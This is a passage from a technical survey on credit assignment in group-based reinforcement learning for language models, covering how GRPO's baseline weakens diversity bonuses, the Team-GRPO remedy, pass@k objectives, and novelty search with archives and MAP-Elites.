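$$\text{own}(y)=\mathbb{E}\big[r_k \,\big|\, y_k=y\big],\qquad \text{ext}(y)=\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{i\neq k} r_i \,\Big|\, y_k=y\Big].$$

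The own value is the expected reward of $y$ itself. The second quantity is the expected total reward of the other outputs in a group that contains $y$, and it measures the externality of $y$.

Write $s(y)$ for $\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y)$, the direction that makes $y$ more likely. Changing the probability of one rollout can affect every reward in the group, so the true gradient multiplies each direction by the group's total reward:

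$$\nabla J=\frac1K\sum_{k=1}^{K}\mathbb{E}\big[(r_1+\dots+r_K)\,s(y_k)\big].$$

With $y_k$ fixed, averaging over its groupmates gives $\text{own}(y_k)$ for its own reward and $\text{ext}(y_k)$ for the sum of the other rewards. All $K$ terms are equal, so $\nabla J=\mathbb{E}[(\text{own}(y)+\text{ext}(y))\,s(y)]$.

REINFORCE, the basic policy-gradient method, multiplies $s(y_k)$ by $r_k$ alone, minus a baseline that doesn't depend on the group. The same averaging leaves only $\text{own}(y)$. A group baseline also subtracts the groupmates' mean reward, which averages to $\text{ext}(y_k)/(K-1)$. GRPO's mean includes the rollout's own reward as well, but that only makes the step smaller. Leaving aside the division by the standard deviation, all three updates therefore follow

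$$\mathbb{E}\big[(\text{own}(y)+\alpha\,\text{ext}(y))\,s(y)\big].$$

| Update | $\alpha$ | Outputs that it favours |
|---|---|---|
| True gradient of $J$ | $1$ | Those that raise the group's total reward |
| REINFORCE, no group baseline | $0$ | Those with a high reward of their own |
| GRPO | $-1/(K-1)$ | Those that beat their groupmates' average |

Under an absolute reward, $\text{ext}(y)$ is the same for every output and does not affect the expected update, so the three agree. Under a relative reward, GRPO penalises an output for raising the rewards of other outputs in its group. Gao and colleagues call this a tournament because the advantages in a group sum to zero. They compare it to natural selection in small populations, which can favour animals that harm their competitors. Larger groups bring $\alpha$ closer to 0 but never to 1.

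A trainer might reasonably choose $\alpha=0$ instead of $\alpha=1$ to credit each output as if its groupmates were fixed. A negative $\alpha$ is harder to justify when the reward is meant to improve the set.

### How much of a diversity bonus survives

Suppose each rollout earns its quality $f(y)$ plus $\lambda$ times the share of groupmates that differ from it. An output with probability $\pi(y)$ can expect a share of $1-\pi(y)$. Difference is mutual, so the output also adds $1/(K-1)$ to the share of each groupmate that differs from it. Over all $K-1$ groupmates, that again comes to $1-\pi(y)$. Up to a constant, the update therefore follows

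$$f(y)+\lambda(1+\alpha)\big(1-\pi(y)\big).$$

The true gradient gives the bonus a weight of 2, and GRPO gives it $(K-2)/(K-1)$. The share that survives is

$$\frac{K-2}{2(K-1)},$$

which is 0 for groups of two, 1/3 for groups of four and 3/7 for groups of eight. It never reaches one half, while quality keeps its full weight. A bonus that compares three outputs at a time keeps less than a third.

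Suppose $K=2$ and both answers have a quality of 0.8. The reward is $q(1+2d)$, where $d$ is 1 if the answers differ and 0 if they are copies. Two different answers earn 2.4 each and two copies earn 0.8 each, but every answer's advantage is zero in both cases, so the update can't favour variety. If the qualities differ, the first answer's advantage is $\tfrac12(q_1-q_2)(1+2d)$. The bonus then triples the better answer's advantage when the two answers are different, which speeds up the loss of variety.

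The error also changes where training ends. Suppose 50% of people choose answer A in a survey, 30% choose B and 20% choose C, and the model should answer in the same proportions. Gao and colleagues use the reward $2t(y_k)$ minus the share of the other samples in the group that give the same answer, where $t$ is the target proportion. The mean reward is highest when the policy matches the target. The update follows $2t(y)-(1+\alpha)\pi(y)$, and training settles when this value is equal for all the answers still in use and no higher for the rest.

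| Update | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| True gradient | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| REINFORCE | 0.67 | 0.27 | 0.07 |
| GRPO, $K=8$ | 0.72 | 0.26 | 0.02 |
| GRPO, $K=4$ | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0 |
| GRPO, $K=2$ | 1 | 0 | 0 |

With groups of four, $1+\alpha$ is 2/3, so the value for A is $1-\tfrac23(0.8)=0.47$ and the value for B is $0.6-\tfrac23(0.2)=0.47$. C's value is only 0.4 even when it never appears, which is below the value of A and B, so it can't return. With groups of two, the penalty for matching is the same for both rollouts and cancels, so the more popular answer always wins. REINFORCE also overshoots, and its final squared distance from this target equals that of a model that picks each answer a third of the time.

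### Team-GRPO and difference rewards

The remedy is to credit each output with its marginal contribution. Gao and colleagues' method, Team-GRPO, sets the advantage to $K$ times the change that the output makes to the group's mean reward:

$$A_k=K\big[\bar r(G)-\bar r(G\setminus\{y_k\})\big].$$

The second term is the mean reward of the group $G$ with $y_k$ removed, recalculated as if the remaining outputs were the whole group. It doesn't depend on $y_k$, so the usual argument for baselines holds again and the expected update follows the true gradient.

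Suppose three rollouts answer "Paris" with a quality of 1 and one answers "Lisbon" with a quality of 0.2. Each rollout's reward is its quality plus the share of the other rollouts that answer differently, so each "Paris" gets 1.33 and "Lisbon" gets 1.2. The mean reward is 1.3, so GRPO gives "Lisbon" an advantage of −0.1. But without "Lisbon" the mean would be 1, and Team-GRPO gives "Lisbon" an advantage of +1.2, four times the difference between the two means. Removing one "Paris" would raise the mean to 1.4, so each "Paris" gets −0.4.

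The idea comes from systems with many agents. In 2001, Wolpert and Tumer studied how to reward the members of a collective so that serving their own interests also serves the whole. A *difference reward* equals an agent's marginal contribution to the system's score. In a real team, it can be hard to tell how the system would have done without a given agent, but with independent samples from one policy, the trainer can calculate this exactly by leaving one sample out.

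Recomputing the set's reward with each answer removed takes no extra model calls when the reward is built from pairwise distances, because the trainer only deletes a row and a column from a table it already has. A reward from a judge of the whole set needs $K$ more calls. With groups of two, removing one answer leaves nothing to compare the other with, so Team-GRPO instead subtracts an estimate of the pair's expected total reward, based on the other answer and the rest of the batch. The correct signal is also noisier than a leave-one-out group baseline. In exact calculations, its variance was 1.1 to 2.1 times as high for groups of four or more, and 5.3 times as high for groups of three.

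### Tests on survey questions and open-ended prompts

Gao and colleagues first tested their predictions on prompts with four labelled options, where they could read the model's exact probabilities. The options had qualities of 1, 0.5, 0.2 and 0, and the reward included a bonus for differing from groupmates. They trained a 9-billion-parameter Qwen model in 12 configurations for which the theory gives a formula. In each, the absolute differences between the final and predicted probabilities added up to at most 0.018. GRPO with groups of two always chose the best option, even when the bonus was five times that option's quality. Team-GRPO gave the best option a probability of about 0.54 at every group size.

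They then trained the same model on GlobalOpinionQA, which records how people in many countries answered survey questions. The model had to answer as a randomly chosen adult from a given country. They trained it on 32,372 question-country pairs and tested it on 510 unseen questions. Each run used 256 rollouts per step for 200 steps. The table shows the squared distance from the human answers, which was 0.197 before training.

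| Method | $K=2$ | $K=4$ | $K=8$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 0.491 | 0.181 | 0.179 |
| REINFORCE | 0.131 | same expected update | same expected update |
| Arabi and colleagues' reward, group mean subtracted | same as GRPO | 0.096 | 0.073 |
| Poly-EPO, using pairs | not possible | 0.078 | 0.074 |
| Team-GRPO | 0.081 | 0.074 | 0.077 |

With groups of two, GRPO more than doubled the error. On 97% of the test items, at least 90% of the model's samples gave the same answer. Dividing by the standard deviation made no real difference. Leaving out the group baseline removed most of the damage, and REINFORCE did better than GRPO at any group size. Across 13 configurations, the predicted and measured shares of the most common answer had a correlation of 0.995. These results leave little doubt that the baseline caused the samples to collapse onto one answer.

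The other test used open-ended prompts and the reward $q(1+2D)$, where $D$ is the average embedding distance to the other outputs in the group. After 150 training steps on 4,000 prompts, the team drew ten samples for each of 400 NoveltyBench prompts. The benchmark's utility score adds up the quality of the distinct answers and gives later samples less weight. The results are averages over three training runs.

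| Model | Distinct answers | Utility | Quality of first sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 4.33 | 4.01 | 7.58 |
| GRPO, groups of 2 | 2.65 | 3.44 | 9.04 |
| Team-GRPO, groups of 2 | 4.56 | 4.61 | 8.51 |
| GRPO, groups of 8 | 3.51 | 4.12 | 9.07 |
| Team-GRPO, groups of 8 | 4.55 | 4.68 | 8.70 |

When asked for a random prime below 50, the GRPO model trained on pairs gave 23 in seven of ten samples, while the Team-GRPO model gave six different primes. Team-GRPO mostly preserved the model's existing variety while improving quality. The model that supplied the training reward came from the same family as the benchmark's scorer, so a repeat evaluation on 100 prompts used Claude Sonnet 5.5 as judge. Team-GRPO still gave 2.09 more distinct answers than GRPO with groups of two and 1.34 more with groups of eight.

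GRPO also moved much further from the original model. Comparing checkpoints at equal distances from that model reduced Team-GRPO's lead in utility with groups of two from 1.16 to 0.84, but the lead remained clear.

### Whether existing methods need the correction

DARLING raised both quality and diversity, even though it subtracts the group mean from a reward that multiplies the two. This is compatible with the analysis because DARLING used groups of eight, for which the identity predicts a weaker incentive for variety but still some incentive. Gao and colleagues calculated where training would settle with a classifier that, like DARLING's, sorts answers into clusters. In their calculation, GRPO reached 93% of Team-GRPO's group reward with groups of eight and 0% with groups of two.

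The NoveltyBench experiment was a harsher test than DARLING's own. DARLING's diversity factor runs from 0 to 1, so a fully repeated answer earns nothing. In Gao and colleagues' GRPO runs with pairs, the average embedding distance was only about 0.15 late in training, so the factor $1+2D$ was about 1.3 and a repeated answer still earned most of the reward. This is probably much of the reason GRPO lost variety in that experiment even with groups of eight.

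Subtracting the mean of the groupmates' rewards without introducing bias requires those rewards to be independent of the output. The GAPO paper argues that its estimator is unbiased because the reward formula doesn't contain the model's parameters. That premise is correct, and the derivation above relies on it too, but it means only that the reward itself needs no differentiation, not that the groupmates' rewards are independent of the output. In GAPO's groups of 32, the frequency penalty keeps 15/31 of its weight.

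This mistake does little harm in GAPO's own setting, where every valid answer should be equally common, because training with a weakened penalty for common answers still settles on equal shares. It settles on the wrong shares when the targets are uneven, as in the survey, or when the penalty competes with differences in quality.

A trainer can also correct a simple bonus by increasing its weight. For a mutual comparison such as the share of groupmates that differ, the right multiplier in a group of $K$ outputs is $2(K-1)/(K-2)$, which is 3 for groups of four and 7/3 for groups of eight. Gao and colleagues tripled the bonus in their four-option test with groups of four, and GRPO settled almost exactly where Team-GRPO did. For such bonuses, Team-GRPO's advantages are identical in every group to GRPO's with the corrected weight, apart from a constant factor. Trainers who already choose the weight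 by trial and error may therefore have corrected the problem without knowing it.

Arabi and colleagues' survey reward approximates this correction by doubling the penalty for matching a groupmate. The exact multiplier for their groups of 64 is 2.03.

No multiplier works for groups of two, because no bonus is left to multiply. No multiplier is exact when each output's bonus depends on its own quality, as in DARLING, because two outputs then gain different amounts from the same difference. In Gao and colleagues' calculations with graded quality and continuous distances, the best weight brought GRPO to 11% of Team-GRPO's group reward for groups of two, 89% for four and 96% for eight. Their NoveltyBench runs varied the weight only for groups of two, so retuning might have closed part of the gap at eight. Therefore, the case for a new estimator is strong for very small groups and modest for groups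 of eight or more.

### Credit for containing a correct answer

Pass@k has the same credit problem, since one success is enough for the whole set. If each attempt succeeds with probability $p$, then pass@k is $1-(1-p)^k$. Thrampoulidis, Mahdavi and Deng (2025), in *Advantage Shaping as Surrogate Reward Maximization*, write its gradient as

$$\nabla\,\text{pass@}k=k\,(1-p)^{k-1}\,\nabla p.$$

The factor $(1-p)^{k-1}$ is the probability that the other $k-1$ attempts all fail, the only case in which another success matters. With $k=8$, the weight is 3.8 for a problem that the model solves 10% of the time and 0.06 for one that it solves half the time. For any single problem, the update has the same direction as in ordinary training. Pass@k training therefore changes how much each problem counts but gives no direct preference to a second correct method.

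A trainer doesn't know $p$ and has to estimate the gradient from samples. Walder and Karkhanis (2025), in *Pass@K Policy Optimization*, do this by considering every subset of size $k$ among $n$ samples. A subset scores 1 if it contains a correct answer, and all its members share in that score. If $c$ of the samples are right, the weights are

$$w_{\text{right}}=\frac kn,\qquad w_{\text{wrong}}=\frac kn\left[1-\binom{n-1-c}{k-1}\Big/\binom{n-1}{k-1}\right].$$

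With four samples and $k=2$, a right answer always gets 1/2. A wrong answer gets 1/6 if only one of the other three answers is right, because only one of its three possible pairs contains a right answer. If all three others are right, it also gets 1/2, because each of its pairs contains a right answer.

Walder and Karkhanis used a less noisy version in their experiments, which subtracts the score of the subset without the output. *On Advantage Estimates for Max@K Policy Gradients* goes further and centres the credit so that it sums to zero in every group. All three versions give the same update on average.

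| Right answers out of 4 | Plain: right, wrong | Marginal contribution: right, wrong | Centred: right, wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/2, 1/6 | 1/2, 0 | 1/2, −1/6 |
| 2 | 1/2, 1/3 | 1/3, 0 | 1/6, −1/6 |
| 3 | 1/2, 1/2 | 1/6, 0 | 0, 0 |
| 4 | 1/2, – | 0, – | 0, – |

MaxPO centres each output's marginal contribution by subtracting the average credit of its groupmates, recalculated with that output left out. The trainer uses each output as a competitor when calculating its groupmates' credit, so without the recalculation the average would depend on the output itself, the same flaw as in GRPO. On two models trained for pass@2, MaxPO improved average pass@256 by 5.2% and 2.4% over Walder and Karkhanis's version. An estimate of gradient noise was 77% lower at the end of training.

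Walder and Karkhanis trained two models on the 12,000 training problems of the MATH benchmark with 16 samples per problem. They varied the $k$ used in training and measured accuracy on held-out problems, averaged over three runs.

| Training $k$ | Gemma2-9B: pass@1 | pass@4 | pass@16 | Llama3.1-8B: pass@1 | pass@4 | pass@16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 22.2 | 30.7 | 42.6 | 51.2 | 53.7 | 56.8 |
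| 2 | 21.5 | 32.9 | 45.3 | 49.7 | 55.5 | 58.7 |
| 4 | 21.3 | 34.9 | 47.1 | 49.2 | 57.8 | 59.3 |
| 8 | 20.7 | 33.7 | 48.4 | 48.6 | 56.3 | 61.9 |

Each measure was highest when the training $k$ was equal to or closest to the $k$ used in the test. Raising the training $k$ from 1 to 8 increased pass@16 by 5 to 6 points but lowered single-attempt accuracy by 1.5 to 2.5 points. Starting with $k=8$ and switching to $k=1$ after 1,500 steps avoided that loss and kept a gain in pass@k.

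Setting $k$ to the full group size of 16 did worse than $k=8$, even on pass@16, where Gemma reached 44.8. With $k=16$, a correct answer has a marginal contribution only if it is the only one in its group, so most groups with a correct answer provide no training signal.

On the easier public puzzles of ARC-AGI-1, a test of abstract reasoning, training for $k=8$ raised Gemma's single-attempt accuracy to 26.7%, compared with 2.0% for ordinary training. Walder and Karkhanis suggest that better exploration explains the difference. The difference can't come from groups in which every attempt fails, because these give no signal under either method.

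The same approach works for graded rewards. Max@k is the expected best score among $k$ samples, and training for it favours riskier policies. In Walder and Karkhanis's toy example, the reward rises up to a limit and drops to zero beyond it. The larger $k$ is, the closer the best policy samples to the limit, because one good sample makes up for several that overshoot.

### Credit when the set must also be varied

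A model can have a perfect pass@k without any variety in its answers. If factoring and the quadratic formula both always solve an equation, a model that always factors has a pass@k of 1. GX-Chen, Anand and colleagues (2026) point out in *Using Reward Uncertainty to Induce Diverse Behaviour in Reinforcement Learning* that such objectives always have an optimal policy that gives the same answer every time. A trainer who wants several methods has to score the set partly on its variety.

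*SetPO* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) computes a diversity score for the whole group and credits each rollout with the change in that score when the trainer removes that rollout. The score is the group's average of $-\log(1+m)$, where $m$ is a rollout's mean similarity to the others. The trainer adds this credit after calculating the GRPO advantage, so subtracting the group mean doesn't cancel it. Gao and colleagues show that the credit has the same form as Team-GRPO's.

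In training on grade-school problems with six rollouts each, adding SetPO's credit to GRPO raised a 7-billion-parameter model's average accuracy on six benchmarks from 47.2% to 52.8%. Adding it to DAPO, a stronger variant of GRPO, raised accuracy from 51.7% to 53.8%. On an arithmetic puzzle with many possible solutions, the model found at least two solutions for 415 problems, up from 351. The baselines had no diversity reward, so these results don't show how much of the gain comes from the way SetPO divides the credit.

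*Polychromic Objectives for Reinforcement Learning* (Hamid, Orney et al., 2025) gives every member of a set the same advantage. A set's score is its average reward multiplied by the share of its rollouts that are distinct. From each of several starting points, the method samples eight rollouts, forms sets of four and compares each set's score with the average over sets. Shared credit works here because the method compares sets. A failed but unusual rollout can receive credit when others in its set succeed, which Hamid and colleagues see as a way to encourage exploration.

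For the same set score, however, shared credit and leave-one-out credit have the same expected update, though shared credit is usually noisier. Leave-one-out credit subtracts the score of the set without a given rollout, which doesn't depend on that rollout and so serves as an ordinary baseline. The encouragement to explore must therefore come from the set score, not from how credit is divided.

In BabyAI, a grid world in which an agent follows written instructions, the method succeeded in 80.2% of attempts at reaching an object, compared with 73.0% for REINFORCE. For picking up an object, the method succeeded in 63.2% of attempts, REINFORCE in 39.8%, and REINFORCE with an exploration bonus in 56.0%. When the agent started in a different room, the method succeeded in 60.6% of attempts at reaching an object, compared with 41.3% for REINFORCE. The method has to restart from intermediate states,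 so it works only where the environment can be reset.

Poly-EPO, a 2026 method for language models, scores a set by its correctness multiplied by the number of different strategies. To assign credit to each rollout, it samples more rollouts than a set contains and averages the advantages of all the sets that include that rollout. It follows the same gradient as Team-GRPO, which is why the two nearly tied on the survey questions. In Gao and colleagues' calculations, plain GRPO applied to the Poly-EPO reward settled on a single correct strategy, and its result fell from 67% of Team-GRPO's with groups of two to 44% with groups of eight.

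When a group contains copies, leave-one-out credit can give all of them nothing. In the earlier count of different cities, each of the three "Paris" answers gets 0. *Breaking Winner-Takes-All* (2026) instead uses the Shapley value, which averages an output's contribution over every order in which the group could have formed. Each "Paris" comes before the other two in a third of the orders, so it gets 1/3. "Lisbon" gets 1, and the credits add up to the full score of 2. In that paper's coverage score, wrong answers get no credit.

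The Shapley value also changes what training optimises, because it counts contributions to small subsets as well as to the full group. When it is used directly as an advantage, training optimises a weighted sum of the expected scores of sets of every size up to $K$, with weight $1/n$ for sets of size $n$, rather than the expected score of the full group alone. This may be useful when nobody knows how many samples a user will draw.

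A method can also compare whole groups first and then divide the result among their members. *Pushing Biomolecular Utility-Diversity Frontiers with Supergroup Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) does this for molecule design by comparing the diversity of several groups generated under the same conditions. In a group that is more diverse than the others, the molecules with the largest leave-one-out contributions get most of the extra reward. The division preserves the group's average diversity reward.

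GX-Chen and colleagues object to diversity scores more generally, because a varied but poor policy can outrank a better one that is less varied. Their alternative uses several reward functions, which might represent different users' tastes. For each function, only the best output in the group earns credit, equal to the difference between its reward and the runner-up's. If there are $m$ equally likely reward functions, and each accepts one answer that no other function accepts, the unique best policy gives each of those answers with probability $1/m$, even with only two outputs per group. The trainer no longer has to define a distance between answers, but does have to supply a realistic range of reward functions.

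## Novelty search and its archive of past behaviour

A group of outputs can be varied and still repeat what the previous group did. Comparing outputs within a group can't detect this, because they all come from the same training step, so novelty search also compares each output with an archive of earlier ones. Lehman and Stanley (2008) introduced the method in *Exploiting Open-Endedness to Solve Problems Through the Search for Novelty* to evolve controllers for simulated robots.

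An evolutionary algorithm keeps a population of candidates and makes new ones by randomly altering copies of those with the highest fitness. Fitness usually measures progress towards a goal. Novelty search replaces it with a relative reward and leaves the rest of the algorithm unchanged.

### The algorithm step by step

1. Run every individual, for example by letting each controller drive a robot through a maze.
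2. Summarise what each individual $x$ did in a behaviour descriptor $b(x)$, such as the robot's final position.
3. Find the $k$ descriptors nearest to $b(x)$, written $\mu_1,\dots,\mu_k$, among the rest of the population and the archive. The novelty score is the average distance to them:

$$\rho(x)=\frac1k\sum_{i=1}^{k}\operatorname{dist}\big(b(x),\mu_i\big).$$

4. Select the individuals with the highest scores as parents of the next generation.
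5. Copy some of the descriptors into the archive.

Suppose the descriptor is a single number, $k=2$ and the archive holds 0 and 10. If the rest of the population is at 4 and 6, a behaviour at 5 has its two nearest neighbours at a distance of 1, so it scores 1. If the rest of the population is at 0 and 1, its two nearest neighbours are at distances of 4 and 5, so the same behaviour scores 4.5.

The archive doesn't change either score, but it does change the score of a behaviour at 9. With the population at 0 and 1, that behaviour would score 8.5 without the archive. The 10 stored in the archive lowers the score to 4.5, because the search has already produced a behaviour close to 9.

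Lehman and Stanley used $k=15$ and archived an individual when its novelty exceeded a threshold. They lowered the threshold by 5% if 2,500 evaluations passed without an addition, and raised it by 20% if more than four individuals entered in that time. The archive therefore kept growing slowly even as highly novel individuals became rarer.

### The deceptive maze

In the maze experiments, a small neural network steered a robot using six distance sensors and four sensors that detected the direction of the goal. The networks evolved through NEAT, an algorithm that starts with simple networks and gradually adds neurons and connections. Each run had a population of 250 and a limit of 250,000 evaluations. One version selected robots that finished close to the goal, another selected robots that finished in unusual places, and a control version selected at random.

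| Selection | Medium maze solved | Hard maze solved |
|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 40 of 40 runs | 39 of 40 |
| Closeness to the goal | 40 of 40 | 3 of 40 |
| Random | 21 of 40 | 4 of 40 |

On the medium maze, novelty search needed an average of 18,274 evaluations, while goal-directed search needed 56,334. On the hard maze, rewarding progress was no better than selecting at random.

Rewarding progress toward the goal failed because the hard maze had dead ends near the goal, while the route to the goal led through areas that scored much worse. Selection removed controllers that had learned the first part of the route because they finished farther from the goal than controllers stuck in dead ends. Novelty search stops rewarding a dead end once many robots have finished there. The outer walls also helped, since a robot could reach new places only by learning to steer around obstacles.

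Lehman and Stanley (2011) give the same figures for these comparisons in *Abandoning Objectives*, so the two papers describe one experiment. Because they designed the mazes to be deceptive, the results show how badly a progress reward can fail but not how often it does.

The basic finding doesn't depend on their software. *Solution and Fitness Evolution (SAFE)* (Sipper, Moore and Urbanowicz, 2019) used its own grid mazes and replaced the neural network with a list of 16 numbers. Selection by distance to the goal again failed, and novelty search again succeeded.

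### What the population and the archive each contribute

Including the current population in the reference set keeps individuals apart, because two robots that stop in the same new place lower each other's scores. The archive of past behaviour keeps an area from becoming novel again as soon as the population leaves. Without it, the search may cycle between the same few areas.

The evidence is mixed on whether an archive is as essential as this argument suggests. Gomes, Mariano and Christensen (2015), in *Devising Effective Novelty Search Algorithms*, compared three designs on six mazes, with 30 runs per maze for each setting and a population of 200. One design had no archive, one archived the six most novel individuals of each generation, and one archived six at random. They measured how often runs solved the maze and how evenly each run explored 100 equal regions.

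Search with the random archive explored more evenly than search with the archive of novel individuals at every value of $k$, and it had the highest success rates. With no archive and $k=5$, the success rate was not significantly different from the best rate with either archive. Varying the number of individuals added per generation from 2 to 14 made no significant difference.

A random archive beats one that stores the most novel behaviours. Gomes and colleagues cite an argument that storing only highly novel individuals can penalise areas that deserve more exploration. For example, the first robot to enter a new corridor goes into the archive, and its offspring then score lower for finishing nearby. A random archive stores more points where the search has spent more time, so the penalty falls mainly on well-explored areas.

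Without an archive, performance fell sharply as $k$ grew. The worst evolutionary setting used no archive and $k=199$, which averages the distance to the entire population. This average has the same flaw as the mean pairwise distance. Suppose three individuals are at 0 and three at 10. A newcomer at 5, where there is no one else, has an average distance of 5 to the others, but so does a newcomer at 10, where there are already three. With $k=2$, the newcomer at 5 scores 5 and the one at 10 scores 0.

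### Why a search may need to go back

The archive is usually explained as a way to stop the search from returning to old areas. In *Geodesics, Non-linearities and the Archive of Novelty Search*, Salehi, Coninx and Doncieux (2022) argue that a large archive can be useful for the opposite reason. They studied an artificial problem in which all possible behaviours lie along a spiral and the search starts at one point on it.

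Straight-line distance is misleading on a spiral because two points on neighbouring turns look close even when the path along the curve between them is long. Points near the crowded centre therefore get low novelty scores. In one version of the problem, random mutations also tended to move individuals outwards. Without an archive, 20 runs covered the whole spiral only when distance was measured along the curve and the mutations had no outward bias.

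A large archive made both corrections unnecessary. The population moved outwards until the archive had filled the outer turns. The inner turns were then more novel, so the population moved back. These swings grew smaller as coverage evened out. Archives of 50, 100 and 200 entries were too small to produce a full return, and reliable coverage required more than 1,000 entries for a population of only 30.

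In the hard maze, by contrast, Lehman and Stanley limited the archive to 250 entries, overwriting the oldest, and still solved the maze in all 40 runs. The two results are compatible, since finding one exit doesn't require covering the whole maze. A trainer who wants a complete map of behaviours probably needs a much larger archive than one who wants a single solution.

Longer memories cost more, because the search for nearest neighbours slows down as the archive grows. BR-NS, the method that Salehi and colleagues proposed in 2021, replaces the archive with two small neural networks. One has random weights that never change. The other learns to reproduce the first one's output on the behaviours that the search has encountered. If $\xi^*$ is the fixed network and $\xi_1$ the trained one, the novelty of a behaviour $b$ is

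$$\|\xi^*(b)-\xi_1(b)\|^2.$$

The error is small for familiar behaviours and large for unfamiliar ones, and the computation per generation doesn't grow with time. The reference set exists only as a trace in the trained network's weights. The network trains on each generation's behaviours and then discards them, so it may forget old areas, as happens with a small archive. Salehi and colleagues test for forgetting by checking whether the novelty of an earlier population rises again. In the deceptive maze, both BR-NS and an ordinary archive passed this test.

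### Towards uniform coverage

If crowded areas score low and empty ones score high, the search should eventually spread evenly across behaviour space. Doncieux, Laflaquière and Coninx (2019) argue in *Novelty search* that it comes to behave like uniform random sampling of that space. This would be valuable because nobody can sample behaviours directly. A programmer can choose a network's weights at random, but cannot directly choose where the robot will stop.

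Mizuta, Tanaka and colleagues (2026), in *Novelty-Based Generation of Continuous Landscapes with Diverse Local Optima Networks*, use novelty search to generate test problems for optimisation software. Each problem is a landscape of overlapping peaks, and its descriptor consists of the number of peaks and the share of them from which a search can go on to reach the highest. They divided the descriptor space into 900 cells, then generated about 10,000 landscapes with novelty search and about 10,000 by choosing the landscapes' parameters uniformly at random. Random choice produced many landscapes of the same few kinds, and novelty search reached more cells.

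The prediction of uniform coverage holds only if the space of behaviours is bounded, mutations can reach all of it, and the reference set keeps an adequate record of past behaviour. It also describes the long run, and the spiral shows that a search with a short memory can still be far from uniform coverage after 1,000 generations.

In *Population-Based Novelty Searches Can Converge*, Wiegand (2020) tested a simplified version of novelty search in an unbounded five-dimensional space. Coverage stopped improving within 500 generations for every population size tried, although the archive kept growing. Wiegand concludes that the search has a hidden objective of building an archive of well-spaced points with no large gaps. The evidence on spacing is weak, since Wiegand estimates it from the largest distance between archived points instead of the smallest. The stalled coverage is more informative,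 and suggests that novelty search can stop making discoveries even when the possible behaviours are unlimited.

Even in a bounded behaviour space, the population keeps changing after it has filled the space. Doncieux, Paolo and colleagues (2020) found in *Novelty Search makes Evolvability Inevitable* that the search keeps producing individuals whose mutated copies behave in varied ways, and they suggest that the changing reference set helps cause this.

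### The descriptor decides what is new

The novelty score measures only differences in the descriptor. If the descriptor is a robot's final position, two robots that reach the same corner by different routes count as identical. Kistemaker and Whiteson (2011) point out in *Critical Factors in the Performance of Novelty Search* that choosing a descriptor requires prior knowledge of the task. The designer still has to decide which differences in behaviour matter, even though novelty search uses no measure of progress.

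Lehman and Stanley tested how much that decision affects results in the hard maze. They first made the descriptor more detailed by recording a robot's position up to 200 times per run, which gives 400 numbers instead of two. Novelty search still solved the maze consistently and was not significantly slower. They attribute this to NEAT, which tries simple networks before complex ones. The descriptor may also be less complicated than it looks, because a robot's successive positions are close together and so contain much of the same information.

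They then made the descriptor coarser by dividing the maze into a grid and recording only the final square. Only four of 960 runs across 24 grid sizes failed to solve the maze within 500,000 evaluations. The slowest grid, with 16 squares, took an average of 117,107 evaluations, about three times as many as with the exact position.

The harmful change was to use fitness itself as the descriptor, so that a robot was novel if its distance from the goal was unusual. This solved the maze in only 11 of 40 runs. Robots that finish at the same distance from the goal then count as identical, even if one is in a dead end and another is on the right route. Dividing the maze into grid squares also groups different robots together, but only those that finish near each other. Losing detail does little harm as long as the descriptor still separates the intermediate steps that lead to a solution.

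### Where novelty search gets lost

Uniform coverage is a good strategy only when a reasonable share of the space is useful. Lehman and Stanley removed two outer walls from the hard maze, which let robots wander off into empty space. Novelty search then solved the maze in only 5 of 100 runs, because a robot could reach a new stopping place by leaving in a slightly different direction, without learning to navigate the maze. Goal-directed search did no better, solving it in 2 of 100 runs.

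In the open maze that Gomes and colleagues used, 99.5% of the reachable space is irrelevant to the goal, so perfectly uniform sampling would put only one robot in 200 in the relevant part.

Across their six mazes, Gomes and colleagues had the most success with two methods that combined novelty and fitness, and both succeeded in more runs than novelty alone. One added the two scores with equal weight. The other treated them as separate objectives and favoured individuals that no other individual beat on both. Raising novelty's weight in the sum to 75% removed most of the benefit.

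A quality gate, which set the novelty score to zero for every individual below the median fitness of its generation, was less reliable. Search with the gate did better than pure novelty search in the less deceptive mazes but worse in the most deceptive ones, where the route to the goal runs through low-fitness areas. A gate protects the search from useless novelty only if its measure of quality doesn't also exclude the steps towards a solution.

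People can sometimes recognise those steps without a formula. Woolley and Stanley (2013), in *Exploring Promising Stepping Stones by Combining Novelty Search with Interactive Evolution*, let a person pick promising robots from the screen and ran short novelty searches starting from them. On the deceptive mazes, this method was three to four times as fast as novelty search alone.

### Local competition and MAP-Elites

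Adding a global fitness score also makes it harder to collect a variety of good solutions. If hopping robots reach a speed of 2 and running robots reach 10, ranking them all together by speed removes every hopper, including the best one.

Lehman and Stanley introduced *local competition* in 2011 to evolve virtual creatures. It compares performance only among similar individuals. Each individual gets a novelty score and a second score for the number of its nearest neighbours in behaviour space that it outperforms.

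| Robot | Speed | Speeds of its three nearest neighbours | Neighbours beaten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 2 | 1, 1, 1.5 | 3 |
| Runner | 9 | 10, 10, 8 | 1 |

The hopper scores higher although it is much slower. Performance matters, but the reference set is small enough that good hoppers survive. Novelty rewards distance from the neighbours, while local competition rewards outperforming them.

MAP-Elites, which Mouret and Clune introduced in 2015, narrows the reference set further, to at most one individual. It divides behaviour space into a grid and keeps only the best individual found so far in each cell. A new individual enters a cell if the cell is empty or the occupant is worse. *Discovering the Elite Hypervolume* compares this arrangement to ecology, where species in separate niches don't compete directly. The archive is also the population from which the algorithm picks parents, and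 it is the final result.

A more detailed descriptor needs a much larger grid. With ten divisions per dimension, two dimensions need 100 cells and six need a million. Picking parents at random from the cells can also be slow. On the spiral, Salehi and colleagues found that a grid archive failed to cover the space in 1,000 generations, because progress depended on repeatedly picking one particular cell. Coverage improved greatly when they favoured parents whose recent offspring had landed in empty cells. That reward depends on what an individual's descendants discover as well as on its own behaviour.

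### Archives of programs and ideas

Recent systems replace random mutation with a language model. The model reads a stored program and writes a changed version, which is much more likely to work than a randomly edited one. AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind introduced in 2025, scores each new program automatically. It stores programs in a database that draws on MAP-Elites and on the older idea of separate populations evolving in parallel. The database supplies the next program to improve and the examples for the prompt.

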